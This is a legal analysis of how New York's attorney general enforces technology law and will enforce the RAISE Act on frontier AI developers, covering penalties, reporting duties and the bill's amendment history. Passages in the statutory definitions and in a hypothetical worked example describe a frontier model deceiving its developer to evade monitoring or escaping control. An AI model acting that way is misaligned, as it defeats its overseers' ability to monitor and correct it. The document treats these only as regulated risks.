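# New York Attorney General's technology enforcement and the RAISE Act

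## The attorney general's office, the RAISE Act and the main terms

The attorney general of New York is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies that break state law. The office has looked into how companies handle personal data since at least the early 1990s, relying mostly on general statutes against fraud and deception. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will give it a statute written for artificial intelligence on 1 January 2027. The Act sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced AI models, and it lets the attorney general seek penalties in court when the largest developers breach those duties. Nobody has enforced the Act yet, so a forecast of how the office will use it has to start from how it has used its older powers.

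### The office

Every US state has an attorney general. *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016), a law review study that draws on public records requests and interviews with the offices' staff, traces the post to the thirteen colonies. In 43 states voters elect the attorney general directly, an arrangement meant to keep the governor from controlling the whole executive branch. Consumer protection became part of the job in the late 1960s and 1970s, and privacy followed. By 1992 New York's attorney general, Robert Abrams, was investigating credit card companies that sorted customers by their shopping patterns for advertising campaigns without telling them. Citron argues that attorneys general can move faster than federal agencies on such matters because they don't have to persuade fellow commissioners and are often the first to hear of a violation. Another reason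 she gives is that many of them want higher office and voters worry about privacy.

Under the state constitution, New Yorkers choose their attorney general at the same election as the governor and for the same term (New York State Senate, *Comptroller and attorney-general, election, qualifications and duties*, 2014). That term is four years. Letitia James was first elected in 2018 and won a third term in November 2026, according to WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026). She will therefore be in charge when the RAISE Act takes effect, so the office's record over her eight years is a better guide to how it will enforce the act than it would be under a newcomer.

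The attorney general acts independently of the governor. Besides suing companies, the office advises state agencies and defends the state against lawsuits. Its description for job seekers, from about 2024, lists five main divisions (Appeals and Opinions, State Counsel, Criminal Justice, Economic Justice and Social Justice) and more than 1,800 employees, including over 700 attorneys. Only a small part of that workforce handles technology cases.

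Most of those cases have gone to the Bureau of Internet and Technology, part of the Division for Economic Justice, which also houses the bureaus for consumer fraud, antitrust and taxpayer protection. The bureau enforces New York's privacy, data security and consumer protection laws online, as well as the laws that require companies to give notice of data breaches. The New York Attorney General's *Assistant Attorney General*, a job notice from early 2025, mentions past investigations into spyware, child safety, broadband speeds and false online endorsements. The same lawyers investigate, negotiate settlements, go to court and draft legislation. A new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which James announced on 17 November 2026, will take over the lead for the RAISE Act, as StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*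 (2026) reported.

### How a case runs

The attorney general's office usually opens a case after a signal from outside. Kelley Drye's *What We Learned from … New York* summarizes a webinar the law firm hosted in early 2024, where Jane Azia, who led the consumer fraud bureau, listed the usual signals: consumer complaints, market trends, issues raised by the press or experts, and the staff's own experiences as customers. One complaint can be enough, according to IAPP's *A year in review*, an account of the office's 2024 cases that Morrison Foerster lawyers wrote for an association of privacy professionals. Data security cases can also start with the company, which must notify the authorities if it suffers a breach. The RAISE Act places a similar duty on AI developers, but they report incidents first to an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's financial regulator,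 which may then share the reports with the attorney general.

A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, which the attorney general can issue before filing a lawsuit. Section 63 of the Executive Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), grants this power, and its subdivision 12 also lets the office sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A company can ask a court to quash a subpoena, but Azia said that courts generally presume the office's subpoenas to be proper, so these challenges are hard to win.

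The staff then set out what they believe happened and which laws they believe the company broke. Azia described this stage as a dual track, in which the office hopes to settle while preparing for litigation. If the two sides agree, they sign either an assurance of discontinuance or a consent order (a settlement that a court enters as its own order), depending on the type and seriousness of the misconduct. If they cannot agree, the office sues.

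A data breach at EyeMed Vision Care, which arranges vision benefits for insurers and employers, led to a settlement. In June 2020 an intruder logged into an email account that EyeMed's clients used to send in enrollment data, and for about a week could read messages going back six years. The account held information on about 2.1 million people, including 98,632 New Yorkers. EyeMed noticed on 1 July, when the intruder used the account to send about 2,000 phishing emails, and began notifying individuals and regulators in late September.

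The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with EyeMed contains the findings of an investigation by the Bureau of Internet and Technology. EyeMed had not required a second login step for the account, although it had required one for remote access to its network for years. It accepted eight-character passwords, kept too few logs to tell which messages the intruder had opened, and left old messages full of personal data in the mailbox. The findings also quote EyeMed's privacy policy, in which the company told customers that it followed "generally accepted industry standards". The office concluded that EyeMed had violated the state's data security law and its general laws against fraud and deception.

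EyeMed neither admitted nor denied any of this. It agreed to pay $600,000 and to maintain a written security program with encryption, regular penetration testing and stronger login rules. One of its officers had to certify compliance within 60 days and then once a year for three years.

### What an assurance of discontinuance does

An assurance of discontinuance is a written promise to stop a practice, which the attorney general accepts in place of a lawsuit. Subdivision 15 of section 63 allows one whenever the office could bring a civil action to enforce a state law. The RAISE Act authorizes such an action, so the office should be able to settle RAISE Act matters this way.

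If EyeMed violates the assurance and the office sues, evidence of the violation counts as prima facie proof that the company broke the underlying law, which is enough to establish the state's case unless the company rebuts it. EyeMed also agreed to pay the office's legal costs if a court finds that it violated the assurance.

An assurance sets no binding precedent because no judge has ruled on anything. The EyeMed assurance disclaims any trial, adjudication or finding of liability, and any use by third parties in other proceedings. Another company facing the same accusation could argue that the statute means something different, and no court would have to follow the office's reading.

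Legal scholars disagree about how much this weakness matters. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, argues that the corporate reforms in Federal Trade Commission settlements become de facto regulations because they shape what companies do nationwide. She also notes the growing prominence of state attorneys general in data protection. On that view, a series of similar assurances can set a standard without any court ruling. Citron thinks that attorneys general rely too heavily on weak informal agreements. Her criticism only partly fits a New York assurance, because a breach weakens the company's position in a later suit, but a long series of assurances can leave the meaning of a statute untested.

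### Frontier models and the purpose of the Act

The RAISE Act applies to developers of "frontier models". During training, computers adjust an AI model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that contains the Act's present text, defines a foundation model as one that a developer has trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The threshold is only a rough proxy for what a model can do or how dangerous it might be.

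Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

In the findings that open the bill, the legislature expresses concern that advanced AI systems built without enough care could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. It acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety protocols voluntarily, but finds that not every developer provides information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. A developer can also drop or ignore a voluntary protocol. Requiring companies to publish their protocols lets outsiders compare their conduct with their commitments, and requiring companies to follow them gives the state grounds to sue if they don't.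 This approach spares legislators from writing technical standards for a technology that the developers understand better than they do. However, each company writes much of the standard for its own conduct, and a cautious company may write it vaguely.

The Act is meant to show the government and the public how these companies handle catastrophic risk, and to penalize large developers that conceal or misstate how they handle it or depart from their own protocols. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, gave automated crime and help with building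 bioweapons as examples.

The Act became law in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators had agreed to amend it in the next session and bring it closer to California's law on frontier AI, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. New Yorkers call the second statute in such a bargain a chapter amendment. The main dates, which the law firm Wiley (2026) sets out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, are these:

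- **June 2025:** the legislature passes the bill.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs it.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the chapter amendment, which replaces the December text with the final version.
- **1 January 2027:** the Act takes effect.

### What can count as evidence

There are no RAISE Act cases yet because the Act's duties do not yet bind anyone. Any forecast of enforcement therefore relies on indirect evidence and on the assumption that the Act survives. Skadden warned in January 2026 that the US Department of Justice could challenge it.

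The statutes are the firmest evidence available. They set out which breaches the attorney general can take to court and what she can ask for, but not how often she will sue or whom.

When a company fights a lawsuit, a judge decides whether the office has read the statute correctly and proved its facts, and an appellate ruling binds lower courts. A loss can also show the limits of the office's power, which a settlement cannot. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) reports that in 2025 the office lost an appeal against a national pharmacy chain because it had defined the market as a single brand. Contested cases are scarce, though, and the most useful ones concern an oil company, a meatpacker and a social media company, so they can be applied to AI developers only by analogy.

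Settlements are much more common. In 2024 the office settled privacy and security allegations with 12 companies, two of which it had already sued, for a total of more than $14 million, according to IAPP's review. Settlements are good evidence of what the office demands. Gibson Dunn found that in 2025 it increasingly combined payments with compliance monitors, operational reforms and limits on marketing. But because each settlement records a bargain and its findings are one side's account, it is not a reliable guide to what the law requires. The published record is also skewed toward alleged violations. Citron found that attorneys general were reluctant to issue closing letters, which would identify practices that comply with the law, so an investigation that ends with the office satisfied may leave no public record.

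Enforcement of New York's first AI-specific laws would be more direct evidence of how the attorney general's office might enforce the RAISE Act, but the office has had little time to enforce them. Its capacity depends on its staff, technical expertise and access to documents. Even with broad legal powers, the office would struggle to prove that a developer violated a technical protocol if it could not assess compliance.

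Much of the published commentary on the attorney general's office comes from law firms that defend companies against it. These firms know the office's habits first-hand, but their accounts warrant some caution because they have a commercial reason to make it sound formidable.

When the kinds of evidence conflict, the statute takes priority. For example, the office has won compliance monitors in settlements, but the RAISE Act's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, so a monitor at an AI company would require the company's agreement or another law.

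## What the RAISE Act requires and which breaches the attorney general can punish

The RAISE Act is in sections 1420 to 1429 of New York's General Business Law. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from the large ones.

The Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI models, and so is Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

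Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers three kinds of incident. A model could give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count toward the $1 billion threshold for property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

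### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe in detail how the company handles ten matters. Three concern its models: the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures that reduce the risk, and the review of both before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. Four concern its operations: cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of using its own models internally. The other three are the use of outside assessors, the adoption of recognized standards and best practices, and updates to the framework.

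The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. These provisions do not stop a developer from weakening its framework, as long as it explains the change publicly and the new version still covers all ten matters.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, a document that developers often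 release with a model, can serve as the report if it contains this information.

Under the Act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving third parties access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company that keeps a model in-house therefore does not owe a transparency report for it, however capable the model is.

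The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because a statement must meet both conditions, a spokesperson's sincere but careless claim could still break the law.

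Developers will recognize much of this from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two statutes require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A company that has prepared these documents for California should have little more to write for New York.

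### What developers must report to the state

Large developers must also send DFS a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that DFS accepts. This duty covers assessments the company has carried out, but the Act doesn't set a timetable for doing them. What DFS learns will therefore depend partly on how much testing each company's framework promises.

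Every frontier developer has to report a critical safety incident to DFS within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Section 1420 defines four such incidents:

- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
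- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

This definition is narrower than the phrase "safety incident" suggests. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. Only the deception incident can qualify before anyone is harmed, and it requires judging how much the risk has increased. The attorney general may therefore see few clear cases of an unreported incident, even if security failures at AI companies are common.

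When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also notify an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. DFS may let developers meet the 72-hour duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that no such standard exists yet.

Finally, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with DFS. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner.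 It must also pay a share of DFS's costs of administering the Act.

DFS's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is in charge. It had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

### Who enforces each duty

The attorney general enforces most of the duties through lawsuits, and DFS enforces the disclosure statement and the cost assessment through its own hearings. The table shows the penalties that the Act itself provides.

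| Duty | Who owes it | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Comply with the framework | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | Same |
| Review the framework every year | Large frontier developers | Nobody expressly | None stated |
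| Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Attorney general, against large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million; none for smaller developers |
| Add risk assessment summaries to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
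| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Attorney general, against large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million; none for smaller developers |
| Make no such statements about compliance with the framework | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Send DFS summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
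| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Attorney general, against large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million; none for smaller developers |
| File an accurate disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | DFS | $1,000 a day |
| Pay a share of DFS's costs | Large frontier developers | DFS | The amount owed |

The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is small. A company that did so for a full year would owe $365,000 plus any unpaid assessments, and the Act does not expressly let DFS shut down the model in the meantime. The attorney general might be able to seek more. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the official text of this part of the Act, adds the DFS penalties to any others available under the Act. A court would have to decide whether a statement that a company must "file" is also a document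 that it must "transmit". If it is, a missing statement would also expose the company to the attorney general's million-dollar penalties.

The same section penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. That term is a drafting error, since the Act defines only frontier models and large frontier developers. It probably means a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, because only those developers have to file disclosures.

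### The four grounds for a lawsuit

Section 1427 gives the attorney general the power to seek penalties. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists four grounds for suing a large frontier developer: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. Private individuals and companies can't sue under the Act.

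The word "compliant" could cause the most argument. A framework that omits one of the ten required matters is clearly deficient, but the answer is less clear if it mentions all ten and commits the company to very little. For example, a developer might write that it will consult outside assessors "where appropriate". This addresses the use of third parties but may not describe the developer's approach "in detail", as section 1421 requires, and the attorney general could argue that it is too vague to comply. She would have a weaker argument against a detailed framework with poor safeguards, because the Act sets no minimum level of testing or protection.

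DFS could narrow this uncertainty. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Such rules could also expand what the attorney general can punish, if courts treat documents required by a DFS rule as required by the Act.

The Act appears to penalize a large developer that lies about the catastrophic risk of its model, even if the developer never mentions its framework. Section 1421 bans false statements about catastrophic risk by any frontier developer, and section 1427 makes large developers liable for any statement that violates that ban. Davis Polk says the Act does not provide for enforcement against frontier developers that make such statements, which is correct for smaller developers but does not appear to be correct for large ones.

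Failure to comply with a framework is in some ways the easiest breach to punish. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, that the company knew of the failure or that the departure was material, and the good-faith exception for statements does not apply. The hard part will be finding out what the company did and comparing it with what it promised in its framework. That comparison is easier if the company promised to run a named test before every release than if it promised "appropriate testing", which leaves room for dispute.

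The list of breaches the attorney general can punish does not include missing the yearly review. If a company let its framework go two years without review, it would break section 1421, but the attorney general would not clearly have a ground to sue. She might still have a case if the framework promised an annual review, because the company would have failed to comply with its own framework. A company could avoid that exposure by describing its update process without committing to a schedule.

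### Smaller developers

A frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue must publish basic transparency reports, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Section 1427 provides no penalty for breaching these duties, and the DFS penalties concern filings and payments that only large developers owe.

This gap could matter because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with wealthy investors could train a frontier model before it had many paying customers. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in March would remain a smaller developer until the following January. If one of its models caused deaths in the meantime and the company concealed the incident, the attorney general could not seek penalties under the Act.

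The attorney general might have a claim under other laws. Section 1424 preserves duties and remedies under those laws, and a false statement to customers can violate New York's general laws against deception whatever the company's size. Those laws are harder to apply if a company simply stayed silent about an incident it should have reported. The attorney general could try to treat repeated breaches of the RAISE Act as illegal business conduct under Executive Law 63(12), but that would be a new use of section 63(12).

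### No injunctions or other orders

Section 1427 provides only for civil penalties, not injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A judge applying this section alone could fine a company for skipping a safety test but could not order it to run the test or withdraw the model.

Other New York statutes provide broader remedies than the RAISE Act. A new article of the General Business Law, which takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, covers privacy settings and parental approvals for online platforms (New York State Senate, *Section 1540 Privacy by default and parental approvals*, 2026). Its enforcement section lets the attorney general seek injunctions, the return of money to victims, the surrender of profits, damages and penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547*, 2026). Another article, also published by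 the New York State Senate, treats repeated violations as persistent fraud or illegality under Executive Law 63(12) and expressly allows injunctions.

An AI developer could use these examples to argue that the legislature deliberately limited the RAISE Act to penalties. The attorney general would answer that, under section 1424, the Act does not limit rights or remedies in existing law. That provision clearly lets her bring a separate claim under another statute. It is less certain whether she can use another statute to obtain an injunction for a breach of the RAISE Act itself.

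The National Law Review expects DFS to examine AI developers as intensively as it examines financial firms' cybersecurity, and says the proceedings may end in consent orders requiring operational changes. That prediction rests on how DFS has used its cybersecurity regulation. But the RAISE Act gives DFS much narrower power to punish, so a developer would have less reason to agree to such an order than a bank whose license DFS controls.

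### A worked example

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test, before every release, whether the new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company falls behind schedule, releases a model without the test, and then announces that it has followed its framework. A month later, staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around the company's monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company does not tell DFS.

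The company has failed to comply with its framework, made a false statement about its compliance and failed to report a critical safety incident. If a court counted these as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million in total. The court could set a lower penalty, because section 1427 ties the amount to the severity of each violation. The company might also defend the announcement by showing that it reasonably and honestly believed the test had taken place.

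However, the Act has no rule for counting violations. A court could treat the skipped test and the false announcement as one violation, which would lower the cap to $4 million. It could also decide that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows an earlier court finding against the company. All three would then be first violations, and the cap would fall to $3 million.

Other ways of counting would raise the total. If the company repeated its false claim in five publications and each one counted, it would have committed seven violations and the cap would be $19 million. Its transparency report might add another violation, since a large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. Counting each day that the incident went unreported would produce the highest totals, but the text gives little support for this. Section 1428 sets its penalty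 at $1,000 "for each day", and section 1427 has no similar words, which suggests that the legislature did not intend a daily count there.

Some New York statutes avoid the problem by specifying what counts as one violation. The penalty section for zero-emission school buses, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 199-P* (2026), seems to count each noncompliant sale. Statements and safety procedures are harder to count than bus sales, so the court in the first contested RAISE Act case may have to decide how to count violations.

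California's maximum penalties would be lower for the same conduct. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, with no increase for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026), so three violations would carry a maximum of $3 million. The same company could face claims in both states, since each attorney general enforces their own state's law.

### Whether the penalties deter

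These sums are very small for the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate it takes in $7 million in less than an hour. If skipping a test let such a company release a major model a few days earlier, the extra revenue could far exceed the highest likely penalty. The company would also discount the penalty by its chance of not getting caught. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, a $7 million penalty has an expected cost of $1.75 million.

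For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, though, $7 million in penalties is about 1.4 percent of annual revenue. Managers would notice that amount, but it is probably still less than a long delay would cost. The penalties therefore burden the smallest companies subject to them the most, and the companies with the most resources to build dangerous models the least.

The news article *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that supporters of the Act stress its public effect, saying the fines signal that safety and transparency are not optional. John Bailey makes a related case for disclosure laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

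On this view, the main harm to a company is a public finding that it broke its safety promises. Business customers might reconsider their contracts, and other regulators might open investigations. A false statement could also lead to claims under New York's general fraud and deception laws, which offer remedies that section 1427 lacks. These consequences could easily cost a large developer more than $7 million.

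This reply is persuasive for false statements to the public, where several laws may apply. It is less persuasive when a company skips a test it never discussed publicly. The attorney general may then have only the penalty for breaking the framework, and there is no publicity unless she discovers the breach. Independent audits would help her discover breaches, whereas higher penalty caps would do little. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act that includes such audits. The proposal would also give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

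## How the bill changed between June 2025 and March 2026

The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the version that takes effect in January 2027. Its penalties were ten times as high, it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, and it banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Hochul demanded a chapter amendment as a condition of signing, and that amendment changed all three provisions.

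The successive drafts are evidence of the role lawmakers intended for the attorney general. Every version makes her the official who sues developers over the safety duties. The versions differ in how much she could sue over, what a court could order, and how much information she would receive without requesting it.

### Drafts before the June vote

The first version, which Senator Gounardes introduced in March 2025, would have had the attorney general supervise developers as well as sue them. The New York State Senate's print of the bill would have required developers to send their safety protocols, annual audit reports and incident reports to her and to no other agency. Developers would also have had to tell her the total cost of the computing used to train their frontier models, because penalties could reach 5 percent of that cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. A company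 that had spent $1 billion could have owed $50 million for a first violation.

Legislators rewrote the bill on 3 June and again on 9 June, according to Open States, a site that tracks state legislation. Under the New York State Senate's 3 June print, companies would send the documents and incident reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and the attorney general could see them on request. The print also replaced the percentages with caps of $10 million and $30 million, which lowered the maximum penalty for any company that had spent more than $200 million on training. The 9 June print, which both houses passed three days later, made the attorney general a direct recipient again, alongside homeland security. Legislators evidently wanted her office to get the information first-hand, but the prints don't explain why they changed course twice.

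The 9 June print also dropped the annual independent audit and a section protecting employees who report dangers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) nevertheless lists an annual audit among the Act's requirements. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, attributes both the audit and the employee protections to the statute as signed. Neither is in the text that the legislature passed and Hochul signed, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) reproduces. Jones Walker probably worked partly from the 3 June print, because its definition of critical harm includes the phrase "limited human intervention", which the final June text had replaced with "no meaningful human intervention".

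Legislators had already removed the audit before Hochul negotiated her changes. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) that Assemblymember Bores's memo on the original bill listed four requirements for AI companies: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, don't fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Only the safety plan and the disclosure of incidents remained when the bill came to a vote.

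The June bill let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" for any breach of the safety duties, so she could have asked a judge to order a company to act or to rule on what the law required of it. The final text omits this power, although Jones Walker's summary says the chapter amendment kept it.

### The three versions compared

The full amended text was not yet before the legislature when Hochul signed the bill, so this account of the December terms relies on her approval memo, statements by the two sides and news reports. Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment in the Senate on 8 January 2026. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 later that month and the Assembly followed on 11 March, according to AI Law Wiki.

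| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Terms announced in December 2025 | Chapter amendment of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as December |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as December |
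| Injunctions | Available | Unclear | Not provided |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No deployment | No ban | No ban |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security | New office in DFS | New office in DFS |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Grounds for a lawsuit | Any breach of the safety duties | Failure to report, or false statements | Four listed grounds, including failure to follow the company's own framework |
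| Disclosure statement and fees | Neither | Fees to fund the DFS office | Both |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The tougher June text formally took effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after signing. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that postponed the Act's start to 2027.

The change from computing cost to revenue freed well-funded companies with little revenue from the heaviest duties. It also excluded some foreign developers. The June bill had covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. One person who had seen the governor's proposal complained to the journalist Issie Lapowsky that dropping this provision "let China off the hook". Lapowsky explains in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that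 the provision's drafters had companies like China's DeepSeek in mind. Dropping it may matter less than the complaint suggests, because the June duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled its models cheaply could have escaped those duties anyway.

Revenue is also easier for the attorney general to check than computing cost, because it appears in a company's accounts. Under the June bill, each developer made its own reasonable assessment of its computing cost, using average market prices for cloud computing. The attorney general might have had to dispute that estimate before she could address the alleged violation.

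The lower penalties and the loss of injunctions reduce what the Attorney General can gain from a lawsuit. The developer in the earlier example, which skipped a bioweapons test, lied about it and concealed an incident, faces up to $7 million in penalties under the final Act. The June bill would have allowed up to $70 million if the company knew its announcement was false. A judge could also have ordered the company to run the test.

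A developer opposing an injunction in court could also cite the deletion, arguing that the legislature enacted a power to seek injunctions and then deliberately repealed it. The attorney general could reply that the amendment replaced the whole article with text based on California's law, so the power may have disappeared without anyone deciding against injunctions in particular. The drafting history also weakens her argument from the clause that preserves existing remedies. The June bill had the same clause and still gave her an express power to seek injunctions, which suggests that its drafters did not think the clause was enough.

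The ban on deploying dangerous models would have let the attorney general sue a developer for deploying a model that was too dangerous, even if the developer had published everything the law required. A judge would then have had to decide how much risk was reasonable. The final Act leaves that decision mostly to the developer, and the attorney general can challenge a release as too dangerous only if it breaks a promise in the developer's own framework.

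The Attorney General will receive fewer early warnings. The June bill required developers to report stolen model weights, failed safety controls and models acting on their own if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final Act, developers must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

Some changes, however, made the attorney general's work easier. The June bill prohibited developers from knowingly making false statements in or about the documents it required. The amendment removed the word "knowingly" and extended the prohibition to statements about catastrophic risk in general. The law has a good-faith exception, but the attorney general no longer has to prove that the company knew its statement was false. The amendment also made failure to follow a framework an express ground for a lawsuit. According to *New York Enacts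 the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026), the governor's announcement had mentioned only reporting failures and false statements, though the announcement may have been incomplete.

On balance, the amendment moved the attorney general away from judging whether a model is safe and toward judging whether a company told the truth and kept its promises. Her office has much more experience with the second kind of case, so its record in deception cases is more relevant to the final Act than to the June bill.

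### What each side wanted

Hochul had the stronger bargaining position. The legislature did not deliver the bill to her until 9 December, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that it would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. Her opening proposal replaced the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, almost word for word, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislators saw this as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a veto looked likely if she held to it.

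In her approval message, Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She also wanted New York and California to have a "unified benchmark" while the federal government failed to act. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because companies that operate in several states would face less of a patchwork of state laws. Its president had argued before the signing that similar laws in the two states would amount to a national standard.

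Vagueness matters more when a prosecutor has wide discretion. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* that the June bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. That overstates her power, since a judge would have made the final decision, but developers would have had little guidance before the first ruling. The drawback of the clearer rule is that a developer can release a model that has failed a safety test if the developer's framework allows it.

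The sponsors regarded California's law as a minimum for New York to build on. A group of parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Other critics of the governor's proposal thought it would achieve little. Lapowsky notes that the large developers already had to meet the same requirements in California, so copying SB 53 would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violators too. One of her sources saw little difference between copying the California law and vetoing the bill.

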